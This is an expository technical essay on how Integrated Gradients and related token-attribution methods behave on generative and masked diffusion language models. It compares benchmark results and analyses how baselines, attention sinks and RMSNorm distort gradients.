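Liu and colleagues avoid using start and end tokens as fillers because these tokens can attract a lot of attention regardless of the text. They can't fully avoid this problem with Qwen, which uses the same token for padding and for the end of a text.

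A contrasting prompt consists of ordinary text and so avoids these problems. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) pair "The parents", which calls for "are", with "The parent", which calls for "is", to explain the difference between the two verbs' logits. This pair would be useless for scoring tokens, because only one token differs and completeness gives it all the credit on any monotone path. It is useful for finding which parts of the model process the difference between the prompts, which is how they use it.

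The user also has to decide whether to interpolate the tokens the model has already generated or hold them fixed. Suppose a model answers a question about Japan with "Tokyo", split into "Tok" and "yo". If the user interpolates "Tok" from the baseline along with the prompt, it will probably receive most of the attribution for "yo". If the user holds "Tok" fixed, the scores measure what the prompt contributes to "yo" when "Tok" is already present. Both choices are sensible, but they answer different questions, so their scores aren't comparable.

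### IG against a single gradient

Liu and colleagues compared IG with Input × Gradient (called Gradient × Input above) on six models, using 1,000 passages from each of two datasets. LAMBADA contains story passages whose last word depends on the whole passage. IWSLT2017 contains German talks with English translations, and the model predicts the last word of the translation.

The comparison isolates the effect of the path quite well. With a zero baseline, Input × Gradient is the IG sum with a single step, taken at the real input. IG here used 20 steps, at $\alpha = 0.05, 0.10, \dots, 1$. Both methods explained the logit of the correct word and combined each token's coordinates into one score with the $L_2$ norm.

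The test replaces the top 5, 10 and 20 per cent of tokens with a filler and combines the changes in the correct word's log-probability into a score. A more negative score is better. The standard errors are between 0.01 and 0.03.

| Model and dataset | IG, zero filler | Input × Gradient, zero filler | IG, PAD filler | Input × Gradient, PAD filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.2 1B, LAMBADA | −1.19 | −1.28 | −1.36 | −1.61 |
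| LLaMA-3.2 1B, translation | −1.04 | −1.04 | −1.27 | −1.46 |
| LLaMA-3.2 3B, LAMBADA | −0.69 | −1.12 | −0.77 | −1.32 |
| LLaMA-3.2 3B, translation | −0.61 | −0.77 | −0.70 | −1.02 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, LAMBADA | −1.71 | −1.72 | −2.06 | −2.06 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, translation | −1.36 | −1.35 | −2.08 | −2.09 |
| Qwen2.5 3B, LAMBADA | −1.39 | −1.39 | −1.80 | −1.81 |
| Qwen2.5 3B, translation | −1.12 | −1.11 | −1.80 | −1.80 |
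| Gemma-3 1B, LAMBADA | −0.69 | −1.56 | −0.81 | −0.80 |
| Gemma-3 1B, translation | −0.87 | −1.36 | −1.02 | −1.03 |
| Gemma-3 4B, LAMBADA | −1.50 | −1.70 | −0.51 | −0.51 |
| Gemma-3 4B, translation | −1.34 | −1.17 | −0.42 | −0.43 |

With zeros as the filler, the 20-step path does clearly worse than the single gradient in six of the twelve rows, about the same in five, and better in one. With PAD as the filler, it does worse in the four LLaMA rows and about the same in the other eight.

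IG's one win, on Gemma-3 4B translation, was also the best result of any method in that setting, including the three that Liu and colleagues propose. They suggest that Gemma's mixture of local and global attention may be responsible. But IG wins only when the filler matches its zero baseline. With PAD as the filler, IG scores −0.42 and the best method scores −0.48, so I would look to the filler for an explanation before the architecture.

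IG's largest loss, on Gemma-3 1B with LAMBADA, also disappears with PAD. But the test may be too weak to separate the methods in this setting, because random token choices already score −0.63 with PAD and every attribution method scores −0.80 or −0.81.

The effects are easier to judge as probabilities. The score integrates over shares of tokens removed from 0.05 to 0.20, so dividing it by 0.15 gives the average change in log-probability. On LLaMA-3.2 3B and LAMBADA, removing IG's top tokens cuts the probability of the correct word to about 1 per cent of its original value. Removing Input × Gradient's top tokens cuts it to about 0.06 per cent, and removing random tokens cuts it to about 22 per cent. IG finds tokens that matter here, but less reliably than Input × Gradient, which uses only one gradient.

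### Attention sinks

Liu and colleagues blame the part of the path near the zero baseline, where they find large gradients concentrated on the first few tokens. They link this to attention sinks. In each attention step, a position spreads a total weight of 1 over itself and the tokens before it, even if none of those tokens is useful. Every later position can see the first tokens, and trained models often put much of the weight on them regardless of what they mean.

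Their evidence is an example in which LLaMA-3.2 1B predicts the word "liberal" for a person connected with Columbia. The plain gradient highlights "Columbia", while IG gives much more weight to the start of the text. At $\alpha \approx 0.01$, the gradient is largest on the first tokens and falls roughly exponentially with position. At intermediate points, it is often largest on function words such as "and".

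This makes attention sinks a plausible cause of IG's poor scores, but the benchmark doesn't test this directly. Its first point is at $\alpha = 0.05$, five times as far from the baseline as the point where the sink is clearest in the example. Repeating the benchmark without the first few points would show how much they worsen IG's scores.

### Why gradients grow near a zero baseline

Attention sinks may explain which tokens get the large gradients, but not why the gradients are large. One cause is normalisation. Models such as Llama 3 rescale each token's vector before every attention and feed-forward block. Arora and colleagues give the formula for the usual version, RMSNorm. Leaving out its learned weights, it is

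$$n(x)_i = \frac{x_i}{\sqrt{\epsilon + \overline{x^2}}},$$

where $\overline{x^2}$ is the mean of the squared coordinates and $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero.

On a straight path from zero, a token with embedding $e$ is at $\alpha e$. While $\epsilon$ is negligible, $\alpha$ cancels from the fraction, so $n(\alpha e) = n(e)$. The block gets the same input as it would from the full-size embedding. Differentiating both sides with respect to $e$ gives

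$$\alpha\, n'(\alpha e) = n'(e), \qquad\text{so}\qquad n'(\alpha e) = \frac{1}{\alpha}\, n'(e).$$

The slope of the normalised vector therefore grows as $1/\alpha$. Intuitively, a change of fixed size rotates a short vector more than a long one, and normalisation keeps only the direction.

The growth stops once $\epsilon$ dominates the denominator, which happens sooner for small embeddings. The table compares two invented embeddings with $\epsilon = 10^{-5}$. Size is the root mean square of the coordinates, and the slope is for small changes perpendicular to the embedding.

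| $\alpha$ | Normalised length, size 1 | Slope, size 1 | Normalised length, size 0.02 | Slope, size 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 1 | 100% | 1 |
| 0.5 | 100% | 2.0 | 97% | 1.9 |
| 0.05 | 99.8% | 20 | 31% | 6.1 |
| 0.01 | 95% | 95 | 6% | 6.4 |
| 0 | 0% | 316 | 0% | 6.4 |

For the larger embedding, the first block's normalised input is almost the same 95 per cent of the way to the "empty" baseline as it is for the full word. Shrinking the embedding still affects the rest of the model, because a residual connection carries the unnormalised embedding past the block and adds it to the block's output. The derivation therefore describes the gradient along one route through the model, not the full gradient.

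### Sums and norms react differently

Whether these large gradients damage the attribution depends on how the user combines a token's coordinate scores into one number. The path only scales the embedding, which doesn't change the normalised vector. The coordinate scores that come through the normalisation therefore cancel when the user adds them up, however large they are, but they don't cancel when the user takes their norm.

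Suppose a token has two coordinates, $e = (1, 1)$, $\epsilon$ is vanishingly small, and $F$ is the first coordinate after normalisation. At $\alpha e$, the slope of $F$ is $1/(2\alpha)$ in the first coordinate and $-1/(2\alpha)$ in the second.

| Method | Coordinate scores | Sum | $L_2$ norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input × Gradient | 0.50, −0.50 | 0 | 0.71 |
| IG, 20 steps | 1.80, −1.80 | 0 | 2.54 |
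| IG, 1,000 steps | 3.74, −3.74 | 0 | 5.29 |

The norm keeps growing as the user adds steps, because each finer grid has points closer to zero. The sum of the scores is stable but wrong, since it should be 1 to match the output's rise from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. The whole rise happens so close to zero that neither grid samples it, and Delta is 100 per cent. Real models also have the residual route, so the failure should be milder, but it could be one reason text generators need so many steps.

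With 20 steps, the first point supplies 28 per cent of each coordinate's score in this example, instead of the 5 per cent it would supply if the gradient were constant. The first four points, up to $\alpha = 0.2$, together supply 58 per cent. IG then behaves like a path method designed to emphasise the region near the baseline, where attention sinks favour the early tokens. Path-Sampled IG, which weights each gradient by $\alpha$, would cancel the factor $1/\alpha$ exactly.

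Liu and colleagues use norms throughout, so their results don't show how IG's signed sums would have ranked the tokens. Reporting sums alongside norms would take almost no extra computation, since both use the same coordinate scores. The size of the embeddings relative to $\epsilon$ might also help explain why IG loses on LLaMA but ties on Qwen.

A baseline of normal length avoids most of the growth in the slope. If two embeddings are equally long and at right angles, the midpoint between them is 71 per cent as long as either, so the slope grows by a factor of at most 1.4 along the path. This is a reason to prefer a real token to zeros. A PAD token with a tiny, nearly untrained embedding would bring back the growth, so it's worth printing the embedding's length before using PAD as the baseline.

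### IG and SIG on six other generators

Ghasemi Madani and colleagues tested IG and SIG on two models from each of the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters. They describe IG's baseline as all zeros but don't specify a baseline when describing SIG. The three tasks were completing known facts, linking related words such as "Japan" and "Tokyo" across a distracting sentence (LongRA), and continuing biographies (WikiBio).

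Their test uses softer versions of comprehensiveness and sufficiency. It randomly blanks out parts of every token's vector, in proportion to the token's score, instead of removing whole tokens. The results are logarithms of the ratio to a random attribution, so 0 is chance and higher is better. These are the averages over the six models:

| Method | Known facts | LongRA | WikiBio |
|---|---|---|---|
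| IG, zero baseline | 0.48 | 2.25 | 1.78 |
| Input × Gradient | 0.59 | 2.40 | 2.04 |
| SIG | 0.26 | 1.36 | 2.55 |
| Occlusion | 0.46 | 3.01 | 3.67 |
| Noiser | 1.81 | 5.07 | 5.58 |

IG again fails to improve on a single gradient, beating Input × Gradient in 7 of the 18 combinations of model and task. The LongRA averages may be unreliable because the two Gemma models have identical scores to four decimals for eight of the ten methods, which looks like a copying error. Excluding Gemma reverses the order of the two methods on LongRA, with IG averaging 2.73 and Input × Gradient 2.31.

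SIG's strong results on BERT don't carry over to generative models either. It does worse than IG on every model for known facts and LongRA, but better on five of six for WikiBio. Occlusion beats it in 14 of the 18 combinations of model and dataset, although exact SIG is equivalent to occlusion when both use the same replacement.

Normalisation could account for part of that gap. If SIG started from zeros, each word's embedding would have to shrink almost to zero before it stopped affecting the first block, and a sum over evenly spaced points could miss most of the change. Checking SIG's integral for each word would show whether this happened.

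Noiser, the paper's own method, has much better results than the other methods in the table. It adds random noise to one input token's embedding at a time, at a level too low to change the predicted token, and scores the input token by the fall in probability. The test also damages embeddings partially and at random, so it resembles Noiser much more than IG, which may explain part of Noiser's lead.

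### HETA's results for IG

*Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* also ranks IG low, but it doesn't state which baseline IG started from, so its results are hard to use for choosing a baseline. The paper proposes a score that combines attention flow, the curvature of the model's output and the effect of masking each token.

On LongRA, IG scored 1.87 and HETA 10.3 on the soft version of comprehensiveness with GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter generator. With Llama 3.1 70B, IG scored 0.13 and HETA 9.9. The gap is much narrower on more conventional tests. On one that deletes tokens in order of importance, IG scored 0.52 and HETA 0.60, again with GPT-J on LongRA. IG ranked last of six methods on all five conventional metrics, but the size of its deficit varied between tests.

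Prompts in another experiment combined a story passage, a science passage, and a question that only the science passage answers. The metric is the share of attribution on the relevant science tokens minus the share on the story. IG scored between −0.28 and −0.41 on four models, so it put more attribution on the story than on the relevant science tokens.

A bias towards early tokens would produce this result, because the story always comes first. The experiment can't distinguish that bias from a general failure to find the evidence. Putting the science passage first in half of the examples would separate the two explanations. The metric also needs checking. The shares add up to 1 by definition, so no method should score above 1, yet the paper reports scores of up to 5.10 for HETA.

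### When MASK is part of the training

Masked diffusion models are trained on texts with anywhere from none to all of the tokens masked, so the mask token gives them a trained input for an absent token. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* presents Steerling-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model of this kind, built partly so that attributions have a valid baseline.

The paper defines the score of an input token as the change in the output logit when MASK replaces it:

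$$A_i = F(x) - F(x_{\setminus i}).$$

This is occlusion, which is equivalent to computing SIG exactly with MASK as the baseline, so it needs no path. Both texts in the formula are of a kind the model was trained on. Like SIG, the formula still gives redundant words low scores.

An autoregressive model could also learn to handle missing tokens through fine-tuning with masks, an approach the paper credits to earlier work. The explanation would then describe the fine-tuned model rather than the original, the same drawback as with classifiers. In diffusion models, however, later training that masks answers but never prompts may make a fully masked prompt unfamiliar again.

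### Are the points between MASK and a word familiar?

With a trained baseline, the baseline end of IG's path resembles a training input, but the points between the ends do not. With two tokens, A and B, training covers four combinations: both masked, only A visible, only B visible, and both visible. Everywhere between the ends of IG's path, each position holds a weighted average of the MASK embedding and a word embedding, which matches none of these four inputs.

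The model may still handle these blends sensibly, as Llama 3 did with blends of "apples" and "bananas". But those are both words, which a model can use as evidence. At a masked position, the model instead has to work out which token is missing, and a half-masked position doesn't clearly call for either.

Diffusion models allow a direct test of whether IG's blended inputs behave like partly masked text. For several values of $\alpha$, the test compares the model's output on the blended input with its average output over real texts in which each token is visible with probability $\alpha$ and masked otherwise. The two agree at $\alpha = 0$ and $\alpha = 1$ by definition. If they also agree in between, there is less reason to worry about the blends. A large gap would mean that IG is adding up gradients at inputs where training did not determine the model's behavior.

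The same kind of sampling can replace IG's path altogether. Draw $\alpha$ uniformly between 0 and 1, make each token other than $i$ visible with probability $\alpha$, and record how much the output changes when token $i$ becomes visible too. With $S$ for the random set of visible tokens,

$$A_i = \mathbb{E}_{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}_{S}\big[F(S \cup \{i\}) - F(S)\big].$$

The average over all possible draws is the Shapley value, so the exact scores add up to the output on the full text minus the output on the fully masked one. Every input is a partly masked text, much like those in training. However, sampling adds noise, and the method needs many forward passes. With 50 draws for each of 30 tokens, it needs 3,000 passes, two per draw. For a masked diffusion model, this method seems to make better use of the trained MASK token than a straight line through the embeddings does.

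### Paths through a model's activations

*Temporally-Resolved Token Attribution Reveals the Generation Dynamics of Diffusion Language Models* takes another approach to the same kind of model. Its method, Diffusion Layer Integrated Gradients (DLIG), puts the path inside the network instead of at the embeddings:

1. Pick a layer and a generation step, and keep the tokens generated so far fixed.
2. Run the model with the real prompt and store the layer's activations $a$, the numbers that the layer passes on.
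3. Run it again with every prompt token masked and store the activations $a'$.
4. Move in a straight line from $a'$ to $a$, adding up the gradients of the generated tokens' log-probability.

DLIG is therefore ordinary IG applied to the part of the network above the chosen layer. It keeps completeness, so the attribution scores add up to the difference the prompt makes to the generated tokens' score. For a model trained with masks, both ends of the path come from real inputs, but the activations in between are blends that might not arise from any text.

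In deeper layers, attention has already moved information between positions, so the activation and score at the position of "channel" no longer describe only that word. The activations at the generated positions also change with the prompt and receive part of the attribution, so the prompt's scores alone don't necessarily add up to the full difference.

The experiments used DiffuGPT-M, a model with 355 million parameters. In one, the model had to follow a chain of facts to choose between two answers. DLIG's scores favoured the facts on the correct chain about as strongly when the model answered wrongly as when it answered correctly. The paper rightly treats such findings as hypotheses to test by intervening in the model.

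I'm less sure about the number of steps. The paper verified completeness with 1,000 steps, where the largest relative error was 0.8 per cent, but used only 12 in its experiments. Halving the steps roughly doubles the error of this kind of sum, so the largest error at 12 steps would be about 66 per cent. This is a rough estimate, because the rule may not hold for so few steps, and most cases had smaller errors. Running the check at 12 steps would be easy.

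### What moves, and what stays fixed

IG on internal activations can refer to quite different calculations, depending on what moves along the path:

| Version | What moves | What stays fixed | Exact total |
|---|---|---|---|
| IG on embeddings | All input embeddings | The network | Output change from baseline to input |
| DLIG | All activations of one layer | The generated tokens | Effect of the prompt on their score |
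| IG on one neuron | One neuron's activation | The input and the lower layers | Effect of resetting that neuron |

The last row follows the formula that Arora and colleagues use to find which neurons matter for a task. The formula interpolates a neuron's activation from its value on the contrasting prompt to its value on the real one. Only one number changes, so the score doesn't depend on the path, as with words in SIG. The exact score is the change in output when the neuron gets its value from the contrasting prompt.

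In practice they computed IG with 10 backward passes, far too few to give each neuron its own path. They presumably moved many neurons together and computed all their gradients in each pass. Scores then depend on which neurons share a path, so anyone comparing two implementations should first check which neurons each one moves together.

They tested the scores on Llama 3.1 8B by keeping the highest-ranked neurons and setting the rest to their average activations. RelP, which uses a single backward pass through a simplified model, outperformed IG in almost all settings. About 200 neurons were enough to reproduce the model's choice between singular and plural verbs almost perfectly.

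RelP treats the denominator in RMSNorm as a constant. This removes the cancellation described above, because a longer vector then produces a larger normalised one. RelP also simplifies attention and the activation functions, so we can't tell from the result how much of its advantage comes from normalisation. Running IG with the denominators frozen and nothing else changed would be an easy way to find out.
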